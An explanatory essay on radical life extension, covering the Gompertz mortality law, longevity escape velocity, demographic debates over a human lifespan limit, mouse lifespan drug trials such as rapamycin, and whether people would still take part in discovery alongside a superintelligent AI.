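# Radical life extension and the role of people alongside superintelligent AI

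## The three questions and the ideas behind them

Radical life extension means living decades or centuries beyond today's limits in good health, by slowing or reversing ageing. No existing treatment does this for people. Interest has grown with progress in AI, because some researchers and technologists expect AI to finish in years the biological research that would otherwise take many decades, and so produce treatments in time for people alive today.

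That expectation raises three questions. Could radical life extension arrive within current lifetimes? If it did, would the people it saved still have anything to discover, or would they only watch machines make the discoveries? And what would it take for them to play a full part? Medicine and demography usually address the first question and philosophy the other two, but all three depend on the same AI. An AI that could work out within a few decades why bodies age and how to treat it could probably do most other science as well. The faster it works, the more people now living will survive, and the less science will be left for them to do. With slower, human-led research, people would have less reason to worry about becoming spectators but would be more likely to die before the treatments arrived.

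### Life expectancy, maximum lifespan and the Gompertz law

Life expectancy is the average number of further years that people of a given age would live if the death rates of one period stayed the same. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts US life expectancy at 79.0 years at birth and 19.7 further years at age 65. The calculation applies the 2024 death rates at each age to 100,000 imaginary newborns. A real baby born in 2024 would turn 80 in 2104 and face the death rates of that year, so the figure summarises mortality in 2024 and is a forecast only if medicine does not advance.

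Maximum lifespan is the greatest age any member of a species has reached. For humans it is 122 years and 164 days, the age at which Jeanne Calment of Arles died in 1997 (Atwal, *Oldest person ever*). The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 in August 2026 (Guinness World Records, *World's oldest person Ethel Caterham becomes first-ever Brit to reach age 117*). Maximum lifespan and life expectancy can change independently. Nobody has broken Calment's record in the 29 years since her death, although global life expectancy rose from 58 years in 1973 to more than 73 in 2023 (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*).

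Both measures are based on the mortality hazard, the chance that a person alive at a given age dies within the next year. The American figures for 2024 below are from Arias and colleagues.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Average years still to live |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39% | 32.0 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 23.6 |
| 70 | 1.81% | 16.0 |
| 80 | 4.62% | 9.4 |
| 90 | 13.80% | 4.6 |

Between 50 and 90 the hazard grows 35-fold, doubling about every eight years. This exponential growth of adult mortality hazard with age is called the Gompertz law. The fit is rough from decade to decade, since in these figures the hazard takes nearly ten years to double in people's sixties and just over six in their eighties, but it holds well enough over adult life to reason with.

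The law goes back to 1825, when the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz, in *On the Nature of the Function Expressive of the Law of Human Mortality*, suggested that death might have two coexisting causes. One is chance, which on its own would make the hazard the same at every age. The other is deterioration, or "an increased inability to withstand destruction". He supposed that, through deterioration, people lose a fixed fraction of their remaining power to resist death in each short interval. The hazard at age *x* then has the form *a·qˣ*, where *a* sets the general level and *q* the yearly growth. In the American figures *q* is about 1.09, so the hazard rises about 9% with each year of age. Gompertz found that the formula fitted long stretches of the English, French and Swedish mortality tables of his day.

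He also saw that the highest age on record proves little about whether lifespan has a limit. If a quarter of survivors died each year from age 92 onwards, and that rate never rose, no age would be impossible. Yet the odds would be a million to one against even one person in three million who reached 92 living to 192.

The law implies that radical life extension requires stopping the risk of death from rising with age, which takes more than the usual sort of medical progress. If doctors halved the risk at every age, each adult would face the risk of someone eight years younger and would gain roughly eight years. If the risk instead stopped rising at its level for a 30-year-old, 0.13% a year, the average person would live nearly 800 more years and eventually die of something like an accident.

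### Curing diseases, slowing ageing and reversing it

Curing a single disease lowers the curve. Removing a disease that causes one in five deaths at every adult age would cut the hazard by a fifth, which adds about two and a half years of life under the Gompertz law. Published estimates are similar. Eliminating all cardiovascular disease would add 2.87 years according to *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases*, and eliminating cancer would add about 2.2 according to *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*. The gains are small because a patient saved from a heart attack by a stent is still old and likely to develop cancer, diabetes or dementia within a few years. In *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) concluded that large gains in healthy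 life require work on the underlying processes of ageing.

Ashwin and colleagues estimated how much longer people would live if medicine cured all the diseases of old age. They sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the age at which each does most harm, and identified a group whose burden keeps rising with age, such as heart disease, dementia, type 2 diabetes and some cancers. Removing the whole group would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy and take it past 90. They say this is not radical life extension, because old people would still die of other things, such as intestinal and respiratory infections. But their calculation does not reduce the frailty that makes those infections dangerous in old age. It therefore sets a rough ceiling on what curing the diseases of old age could achieve, but does not show what a treatment for ageing itself might do.

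Such a treatment could slow ageing or reverse it. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) names slowed ageing after Peter Pan and models it by multiplying a person's calendar age by a constant. If the constant is 1, the body ages as it does now; at 0.5 it ages half as fast, and at 0 it stays young. The paper names reversal after Wolverine, the comic-book hero whose tissues regenerate, and models it as a single treatment at 65 that repairs accumulated damage and returns the body to an earlier biological age.

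The difference between slowing and reversing ageing matters a great deal for people now alive. If a drug halved the pace of ageing from today, a 20-year-old would have the body of an 80-year-old at 140. A 70-year-old would reach that point at 90, ten years later than without the drug. Slowing ageing can at best preserve a person's current condition, so anyone already old would need reversal to regain a younger body.

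Scott and colleagues also show why the definition of radical life extension includes good health. They estimate what people would pay for extra years like those of the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who keep living while their bodies decay. In their model, a 60-year-old values one more year of life at about $258,000 if lifespan is extended but health declines as it does now, and at about $379,000 if the year comes from slower ageing. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the model's settings, but the ranking depends on them less.

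### Longevity escape velocity

People can benefit from a future cure for ageing if they live until it arrives. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey set out the idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004), comparing it to jumping off a cliff wearing a jet pack. Weak thrust only delays the landing, but strong enough thrust carries the jumper up and away, even if it starts halfway down.

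The condition follows from the Gompertz law. An American aged 80 has a 4.62% chance of dying within the year, and one aged 81 has a 5.11% chance. If death rates at every age fell by 10% over that year, the 80-year-old would turn 81 with a risk of 4.60%, no worse than before. Death rates must therefore fall each year by about as much as ageing raises a person's risk, so de Grey put the required pace at roughly 10% a year.

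Holding the annual risk of death steady would add far more years for younger people, though. At 4.6% a year, the 80-year-old would live about 22 more years on average, while a 50-year-old held at 0.39% would live about 250 more. This is the reasoning behind de Grey's best-known claim, that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

He thought the threshold was closer than it looks. A first generation of therapies that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give its users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop a second generation, and so on. In de Grey (2007), *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, the threshold became 30 extra years of youthful life for people in middle age. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on the later therapies. The second generation has to arrive on schedule and work against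 whatever damage the first left behind, and no calculation about death rates can guarantee either.

Life expectancy has so far risen much more slowly than the definition of escape velocity requires. Bostrom noted in 2005 that life expectancy at birth in the best-performing country of each period had risen by about three months a year for 150 years. The global average has gained about three years per decade since 1973. These figures overstate progress for older people because they include gains from the survival of infants and young adults, which do not extend the life of a 65-year-old. US life expectancy rose faster between 2023 and 2024, by 0.6 years, but Arias and colleagues attribute the largest share of that gain to fewer deaths from unintentional injuries. Reaching escape velocity soon would therefore require a break with the trend, and people who expect such a break usually expect AI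 to cause it.

### Superintelligence and full participation

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 description of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would design better ones, and Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He meant this as a measure of the machine's power, but it also expresses the worry that people would have nothing left to discover.

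As of December 2026, AI does not yet meet the definition, though it is close in some fields. The strongest public systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are agents that can plan and carry out long computer tasks to reach a given goal, alone or in teams. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Unreleased models have gone further in mathematics. In May 2026, one from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. At the leading laboratories, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. Its performance on more ordinary paid work is still uneven. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest public model, Claude Fable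 5.2, did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025.

Whether people would be spectators beside a superintelligence depends on what taking part involves. Full participation requires three things: understanding what is discovered, contributing to it, and having a say in what is done with it. In ordinary life, people often have only one or two of these. A man with early prostate cancer chooses radiotherapy over surgery based on his doctor's explanation of the side effects of each. He has the final say over his own treatment, but he could not explain how radiation kills a tumour and did not help discover this. The volunteers in the trials that tested the treatment contributed, many of them without understanding much more than he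 does. A physics student may understand the treatment perfectly without having contributed to it or having any influence over which hospitals offer it.

Few people feel diminished by gaps like these, because other people fill them. Somebody understands the radiotherapy, and the patient could in principle ask them. With a superintelligence, there might be no human who understands a treatment or could have helped to find it. The patient could still choose, but among options that machines had devised and described to him, and it is debatable how much say that gives him.

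### How the two ideas met

The ideas of long life and thinking machines developed separately for most of their history. Benjamin Franklin, who had seen flies drowned in Madeira wine revive in the sun, wished for a way to preserve people for later revival. He wrote that he would prefer being immersed in a cask of Madeira with a few friends to an ordinary death, because he had a "very ardent desire to see and observe the state of America" a hundred years on. Bostrom treats the letter as a forerunner of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can repair them. Franklin's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet speculated that death might one day come only from extraordinary accidents or from ever slower deterioration, the same two causes that Gompertz put into an equation a generation later.

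In the twentieth century these hopes became a movement. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1923 for controlling human genetics, and J. D. Bernal wrote in 1929 about bionic implants and settlements in space. The biologist Julian Huxley supplied the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity can transcend itself by realising new possibilities of its own nature. Robert Ettinger launched cryonics with a book in 1962, and in 1988 Max More co-founded *Extropy Magazine*, around which the modern movement gathered. More's principles included "boundless expansion" and "self-transformation", and unlike Franklin, he wanted the extra time in order to become something more capable.

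The roboticist Hans Moravec linked life extension to machine intelligence. His book *Mind Children* (1988) imagined a robot surgeon that copies a living brain into a computer layer by layer, so that the person continues as software. Survival and machine intelligence would then be products of the same technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI in the first half of this century, made the link more practical in *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), written with the physician Terry Grossman. They advised using present-day medicine to stay alive until biotechnology matures, then using biotechnology to stay alive until nanotechnology and AI can rebuild the body. *Artificial intelligence in life extension* later arranged the same strategy by the level of the AI. Today's narrow systems would help find drugs and measure ageing, which might help some people now alive reach escape velocity.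 Systems near human level would join with people through brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it. A superintelligence might upload minds and reduce the risk of death to near zero. By that stage, in the paper's admittedly speculative account, people would have become part of the superintelligence.

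## What death records show about the limits of human life

Any plan to stay alive until better medicine arrives depends on how fast death rates are falling. In the countries where people live longest, life expectancy is rising more slowly than it did in the twentieth century. Demographers disagree about whether this means human lifespan is approaching a limit.

### The slowing rise of life expectancy

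The best-known pessimistic study is *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published in *Nature Aging* in October 2024. They compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain). Gains in life expectancy slowed in all of these populations except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Olshansky suspects those two differ because they made most of their progress only in the past 25 years.

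Olshansky and colleagues use the phrase "radical life extension" for a modest rise in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, roughly the pace of the twentieth century. Only South Korea in the 2010s and Hong Kong in the 1990s sustained that pace, according to a summary of the study on the medical website Peter Attia MD. In the 2010s, life expectancy rose by less than 0.2 years per year in eight of the ten populations. One reason is that few people in these places now die young. Preventing every death before the age of 50 would add only 1 to 1.5 years to life expectancy, so nearly all further gains have to come from old people living longer.

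The study also estimated that, at current death rates, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 will reach 100, compared with 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. Olshansky and colleagues think the share is unlikely to rise above 15% of women and 5% of men anywhere, as sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports. They conclude that radical life extension is implausible this century "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024).

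Life expectancy based on one year's death rates can stall temporarily without any change in how long people born in a given year eventually live. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore follows birth cohorts, the groups of people born in the same year. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, each cohort in the best-performing country lived on average 0.46 years longer than the one before. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries, the researchers used six methods to forecast the remaining years of life. The gain per cohort fell to between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and no cohort was forecast to average 100.

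Such forecasts can be too low. When Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they could check, several predicted lives that were too short. But much of the slowdown has already happened, so it doesn't depend on forecasts. In Switzerland, 54% of it comes from deaths before the age of five, which fell steeply for the early cohorts and are now too rare to fall much further. Even if death rates improved twice as fast as forecast at every age, the Swiss gain would rise only from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, compared with 0.52 for the cohorts of 1900 to 1938. These results are of little use for judging how long an old body can last, and Andrade and colleagues do not offer them as evidence for or against a biological limit.

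The most recent large study, *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. It divided Western Europe into 450 regions and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed least where people lived longest. Across all regions, men's life expectancy rose by 101 days a year in the 1990s and by 65 in the 2010s. In the top tenth of regions, the gain fell only from 90 days to 77. The researchers conclude that life expectancy has not yet reached its limit, and they point out that people also expected progress to stop in the 1960s, just before deaths from heart disease and stroke fell steeply.

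The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Among women, life expectancy gains slowed even in the top tenth of regions, from 60 days a year to 44. The regions in the top tenth also change. Western inner London, for example, rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019. Gains have slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s, so the steadiness at the top comes partly from new regions overtaking old ones.

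Death rates are falling far more slowly than longevity escape velocity requires. De Grey's condition was a fall of about 10% a year. In the regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied, the chance of dying between ages 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year in the 2010s. Between ages 55 and 74, it fell by 1.2% a year for men and 0.7% for women.

### Lowering the curve and flattening it

Under the Gompertz law, even large medical advances add few years of life. The law gives the risk of death at age *x* as *a·qˣ*, which can also be written as *a·e^(bx)*, where *b* is about 0.09. If medicine halves the risk at every age, people gain ln 2 / 0.09, or about 7.7 years, because their risk at any age equals the old risk at an age 7.7 years younger. The risk still climbs as steeply with age as before.

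More generally, cutting the hazard by a fraction *c* at every adult age delays it by –ln(1 – *c*) / *b* years.

| Cut in the risk of death at every adult age | Years gained, roughly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 7.7 |
| 75% | 15.4 |
| 90% | 25.6 |
| 99% | 51.2 |

The formula agrees well with a calculation that Olshansky and colleagues made from real death rates. They found that death rates would have to fall by 9.5% at all ages to raise the life expectancy of Japanese men from 82 to 83. The formula gives a gain of 1.1 years for a cut of that size.

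If five diseases each caused a fifth of deaths at every age, curing one would add 2.5 years of life. Curing four would add about 18, more than four times as much, because each cure removes a larger share of the risk that remains. That is close to the 17.4 years that Ashwin and colleagues estimated for curing all the diseases of old age. But the risk of dying from the fifth disease would still double every eight years, and it would soon match the earlier risk from all five.

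Slowing the rise in the risk of death with age has a much larger effect than halving the risk at every age. A 50-year-old American has a 0.39% chance of dying within a year. If that risk grows by 9% a year, it reaches 50% at about age 104. Halving the risk at every age postpones that point to about 112. Halving the growth rate from age 50 onwards, so that the risk doubles every 15 years instead of every eight, postpones it to about 158. Even a treatment that prevented 99% of deaths at every age would postpone it by less.

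### Whether lifespan has a fixed limit

A slower rise in the average does not settle whether there is an age that nobody can pass. The Romans put that limit at 100 or 110 years, according to *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*.

In 2016 the geneticists Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued in *Nature* that humans had already reached their maximum lifespan. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016) reports that, in data from more than 40 countries, improvements in survival since 1900 were greatest at around age 100 and dropped off rapidly at older ages. It also reports that in the United States, France, Japan and Britain, the age of the oldest person to die each year rose from the 1970s to the early 1990s but levelled off around 1995. Dong and colleagues put the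 natural maximum at about 115 years and treated Jeanne Calment's 122 years as an outlier. They calculated that the chance of anyone in the world living to 125 in a given year is less than 1 in 10,000.

A series with one death a year is short and noisy, and Calment's death in 1997 fell close to the supposed turning point. The researchers partly answered this objection by looking at the second to fifth oldest deaths of each year, where Scientific American reported the same trend. Five other groups published formal rebuttals in June 2017, according to Kwon (2017) in *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested*. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, traced the result to statistical faults, including samples of varying size and rounded ages. They instead used how mortality increases with age, and found an upper limit that had shifted over time and was still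 rising.

A better test is whether the risk of death keeps growing among the very old. *The Plateau of Human Mortality* (Barbi, Lagona and colleagues, 2018) studied all 3,836 people in Italy who were 105 or older at any time from 2009 to 2015. Officials checked each case against municipal records. The risk of death hardly changed with age in this group. For people born in 1904, it stayed at about 47.5% a year, which leaves an average of 1.55 years to live. If it had kept growing as it does between 65 and 80, it would have been nearly 80% a year by age 110.

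Death rates can plateau even while every survivor is still ageing and their own risk of dying is rising. Frail people die first, so the group that remains each year is tougher than before, and this can keep its average risk level. Barbi and colleagues consider this selection an important part of the explanation for the plateau.

In *Human mortality at extreme age* (2021), Belzile, Davison and colleagues combined the Italian data with records from France and an international database. They found a constant risk of death after 108, with a 49% chance of surviving each further year. Their data would have had a 99% chance of revealing a fixed limit at 125 and an 88% chance of revealing one at 130, so they consider a limit below 130 implausible. Even without a fixed limit, someone aged 110 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130, about the same as tossing 20 heads in a row. At these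 odds, doubling the number of people who reach 110 raises the expected record by only about a year.

All of this depends on accurate ages. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, compared American death records for people born in 1900 with early censuses, birth certificates and military papers. They could not confirm the age in 12% of records at age 100 and in 35% at 109 and over. Among the confirmed cases, the mortality plateau disappeared and the risk of death kept rising with age.

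Age errors become more common at older recorded ages because people who are younger than recorded die at a lower rate. Suppose that one in 10,000 people recorded as 90 is really 70, and that the risk of death follows the Gompertz law. Twenty years later, nearly all the true 90-year-olds have died, and about one in seven of the people recorded as 110 is really 90. After another five years, nearly everyone still alive in the group has the wrong recorded age, and their low death rate makes it look as though the risk has stopped rising. Newman (2018), in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, showed that error rates below 1 in 10,000 can produce a false plateau in death rates.

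Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, defended the Italian study, on which he had worked. He argued that Newman's model requires implausibly many errors at extreme ages, and that the way Italian officials registered births rules out the clerical errors Newman assumed for people over 110. Gavrilov and Gavrilova accept the quality of the records for people over 110 but are less sure about those for ages 105 to 109, which make up most of the data. The plateau is therefore plausible but unproven. Some researchers have also questioned Calment's age, suggesting that her daughter took over her identity in 1934, though most scientists accept the record. Belzile and colleagues got almost the same death rates when they left her out, so the dispute matters little for the plateau.

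Olshansky and colleagues calculated that if the life expectancy of Japanese women kept rising by 0.3 years a year until it reached 110, about 6% of them would live to 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would find this ridiculous. A life expectancy of 110 would produce almost no 150-year-olds if the Gompertz law held at every age, because people reach 150 only if the risk of death levels off. If doctors cut the risk of death on the Italian plateau by 90%, about one in twenty of those who reached 105 would live to 150. The 6% figure therefore depends partly on death rates at ages where there is little reliable data.

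Another estimate near 150 comes from blood tests. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites a calculation that blood markers of ageing would go out of control between 120 and 150, even under ideal conditions. As people get older, these markers fluctuate more and take longer to return to normal after a disturbance such as illness. If this trend continued, people would reach an age at which their bodies could never recover. But nobody has lived long enough to test the upper part of that range, and a small change in the trend would move the limit by many years. The calculation also assumes that resilience will keep declining as it does now, and a treatment for ageing would try to prevent that decline.

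### Why some species live longer than others

Other animals show that no universal law fixes how long a body can last. A chart published with an article by Clara Moskowitz in Scientific American lists record lifespans from 40 days for the worm *C. elegans* to an estimated 15,000 years for a glass sponge. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Venki Ramakrishnan told the podcast 80,000 Hours that no physical or chemical law stops people from living past 110, since some whales and sharks live for several hundred years. But he said living past 110 would require changing the process of ageing.

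The usual explanation for these differences is evolutionary. Vanderbilt University School of Medicine's *Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan talks aging, mortality and scientific innovation* (2024) describes a lecture in which Ramakrishnan said that evolution does not select for longevity but "selects for fitness." Suppose predators and cold kill nine in ten mice every year. Only one mouse in a thousand reaches the age of three, and it has probably already had its young. A mutation that causes cancer at three therefore harms almost no wild mice, so natural selection hardly acts against it. Such mutations build up over many generations, a process biologists call mutation accumulation. In laboratories, where predators don't kill them first, mice have very high cancer rates.

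Selection can favour a gene that helps a mouse grow quickly and breed early, even if the gene damages the animal in old age. This effect is known as antagonistic pleiotropy. Repair also takes energy, and a mouse that will probably be eaten within a year leaves more offspring by using that energy to breed than by maintaining its body for a long life. This idea is called the disposable soma theory.

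The theory predicts that animals safer from outside dangers will evolve longer lives, and bats fit this well. Brandt's bat weighs about as much as a mouse but can live 40 years, while a mouse lives about two. Flight helps the bat escape predators and search for food over a wider area, so a durable body is worth the resources it requires.

People have become safer much faster than their genes could adapt. The Leibniz Association's *In the shadow of selection* (2026) describes a recent review of research on this mismatch in *Nature Reviews Genetics*. It argues that people now routinely live long enough to suffer the late-life harms of a biology that evolution shaped for youth.

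If natural selection had little effect on old age, then human lifespan is not at a biological limit, and the bat shows that a small mammal can evolve to live twenty times as long as a mouse. But ageing would also come from many separate faults, so no single fix would stop it. Vijg gave this as a reason to doubt radical life extension in 2016, saying that any breakthrough would have to overcome the many genetic variants that together seem to determine human lifespan.

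### What records of untreated ageing leave open

The main reply to the pessimists is that nobody in these records had been treated for ageing itself. More people have reached old age because doctors have prevented infections and treated heart disease and cancer. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, agrees with Olshansky and colleagues that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but adds that nobody put a strategy for doing so into practice in those years. He told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that past data can show how long people live with existing medicine, but not whether new treatments could break that limit.

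Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues similarly from evidence that restricted diets, drugs and genetic changes have extended maximum lifespan in animals. The pessimists largely accept this reasoning. Olshansky and colleagues write that the limits they found "are not brick walls", and Vijg has said that therapeutic breakthroughs might conceivably extend life beyond the limit he proposed.

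Death records cannot rule out a treatment for ageing that would radically extend life, but they also give no reason to expect one.

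## Experiments on ageing in animals and people

The best reason to expect a treatment for ageing comes from mice. Researchers have lengthened the lives of mice with diets, changes to single genes, and drugs, some of which work even when started after middle age. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people.

### How a lifespan experiment works

In a mouse lifespan experiment, researchers add a drug to one group's food but not another's and wait for the mice to die. They compare median lifespan, the age by which half of each group has died. They also compare the age by which 90% have died, because a drug that only prevents early deaths can raise the median without helping the oldest mice. An experiment takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000, according to Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*.

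Many published results are unreliable. Laboratory mouse strains are usually inbred and differ in median lifespan, from 251 days in females of one strain to 964 days in another, according to *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development*. A drug that helps one strain may only be treating the disease that usually kills that strain.

Short-lived control groups also mislead. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) lists the mouse lifespan studies of rapamycin, a drug that prevents rejection of transplanted organs. The largest gain is 43%, in males of the common C57BL/6 strain. But the untreated mice in that study had a median lifespan of only 509 days, so the treated ones reached about 728. In the other studies on the list, untreated males of the same strain lived about 800 to 950 days. The drug may only have offset whatever was killing that colony early.

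The Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US National Institute on Aging, guards against both problems. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run each experiment at the same time with the same food and procedures. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* explains that the mice's mothers are a cross of two inbred strains and their fathers a cross of two others, so each mouse inherits a different mixture of their genes, much as human siblings do. The groups are large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory's data are lost. In some experiments, such as those described in *End-of-life pathology in UM-HET3 mice*, staff do little to the mice beyond weighing them four times. The program publishes every lifespan result, including the failures.

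Results from the mice born in 2017 showed why three sites are useful. In *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, Strong, Miller and colleagues (2022) tested both sexes with six drugs that were new to the programme, which gave 12 comparisons at each site. Six of the 12 showed a benefit in Texas, two in Maine and none in Michigan. The untreated mice in Texas died unusually young that year, probably because of something in their surroundings, so a laboratory working only in Texas might have reported several new life-extending drugs.

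The programme has tried 62 drugs, and about a quarter have lengthened life, according to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs*. Austad and colleagues count 14 successful drugs or combinations, nine of which work only in males. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone in male but not female genetically heterogeneous mice* reports three more recent successes. Nobody has a general explanation for why some drugs work only in males. With the diabetes drug canagliflozin, old females had about three times as much of it in their blood as old males, and the drug shortened the females' lives when they started taking it at 16 months.

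### The largest gains in mice

The oldest method is calorie restriction. In 1935, researchers found that rodents lived longer when fed about 30% less than normal. Further studies showed that calorie-restricted rodents also kept their muscles, hearts and kidneys in better condition and developed tumours later. Austad and colleagues put the gain in lifespan at roughly 25%.

Changes to single genes can extend life further. Ames dwarf mice, whose pituitary gland doesn't develop properly and makes too little growth hormone, live over 40% longer than normal mice. This finding offers little to adults, because the benefit depends on what happens early in life. When researchers gave young Ames mice growth hormone for six weeks, the extra lifespan disappeared.

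Rapamycin is the drug that most reliably extends lifespan in mice. It inhibits mTORC1, a group of proteins that makes cells grow when food is plentiful and slows the recycling of their worn-out parts. At the best dose in the Interventions Testing Program, it raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. At least 12 other research groups have tested it in mice.

Rapamycin also extends life when treatment starts late. In the programme's first rapamycin experiment, published in 2009, treatment began at 20 months and raised median lifespan by 13% in female mice. The typical untreated female had only about nine months left at that age, and the drug added nearly four. The same proportional gain in remaining life for a 60-year-old American, who has 23.6 years left on average, would be about ten years.

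Researchers have tried to improve on rapamycin by combining it with other drugs. In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) gave mice rapamycin together with trametinib, a melanoma drug that blocks a different growth signal. Treatment began at six months of age, with about 100 females or 120 males in each group. The Interventions Testing Program paired rapamycin with two diabetes drugs, metformin and acarbose. *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* reports that the combination with metformin was not significantly better than rapamycin alone.

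| Treatment | Gain in females | Gain in males | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, best dose | 26% | 23% | Austad and colleagues |
| Rapamycin and metformin | 26% | 23% | *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* |
| Rapamycin and acarbose from 9 months | 28% | 34% | Strong and colleagues |
| Rapamycin and acarbose from 16 months | 13% | 13% | Strong and colleagues |
| Trametinib | 7.2% | 10.2% | Gkioni and colleagues |
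| Rapamycin in alternate weeks | 17.4% | 16.6% | Gkioni and colleagues |
| Trametinib and rapamycin | 34.9% | 27.4% | Gkioni and colleagues |

The 34.9% gain is the largest of these, but it exceeds the gain from the acarbose combination because untreated females died sooner in the trametinib study. Their median lifespan was 815 days, compared with 868 in the acarbose study, while the median for treated females was about 1,100 days in both. The 34% figure for males on acarbose is also too high, because it includes the Texas site, where untreated males were short-lived. Males gained about 50% in Texas, compared with 25% in Michigan and 13% in Maine. Austad and colleagues use a figure of 29%.

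Mice on both trametinib and rapamycin had less inflammation in several organs and fewer liver tumours. They did no better than untreated mice in tests of running endurance and coordination. They also had high blood sugar, as did the mice on rapamycin alone.

Senolytics have done worse in the programme. These drugs are meant to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and release substances that cause inflammation. The programme tested fisetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, and found that it did not lengthen the lives of mice. The researchers also found no sign that it had cleared senescent cells from any of the three tissues they examined, so the result is better evidence about fisetin than about whether removing the cells would help.

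The largest gain in lifespan in a healthy mammal is about 35% with drugs and a little over 40% with a genetic change. If people gained as much, American life expectancy at birth would rise from 79 to about 107 or 111. That would be an enormous advance, though still short of the age Jeanne Calment reached. It would matter more as a way to keep people alive until better therapies arrive. De Grey's argument for escape velocity starts with therapies that lengthen healthy life by 30%. The best drug combinations do that in mice treated from early adulthood, but mice that start at 16 months gain less than half as much.

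### Why the gains may shrink in longer-lived animals

One reason for doubt is that cancer kills about 80% of the mice in the Interventions Testing Program, and doctors already use rapamycin and trametinib against tumours. A drug that only prevented cancer could greatly lengthen a mouse's life, but eliminating cancer would add just two or three years to human life expectancy.

The evidence on whether rapamycin does more than suppress cancer is mixed. In mice killed and examined at 22 months, it had reduced nine of ten age-related tissue changes, including some in the heart and tendons, though only five of the reductions were statistically significant. In the trametinib study, rapamycin alone lengthened life without significantly reducing tumours. But Lamming cites an extensive study of male C57BL/6 mice which concluded that the drug mainly affects cancer and does not change the rate of ageing.

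Long-lived species may also have less to gain, because evolution has already given them better protection against decay, perhaps through some of the same mechanisms that the drugs act on. *mTOR Complex 1 Content and Regulation Is Adapted to Animal Longevity* makes this case for mTORC1, the target of rapamycin. If long-lived animals already keep mTORC1 under tighter control, a drug that inhibits it has less to improve. The pattern is not simple, though. Worms live only a few weeks, yet rapamycin lengthened their lives by just 9% and 29% in two experiments described in *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species*.

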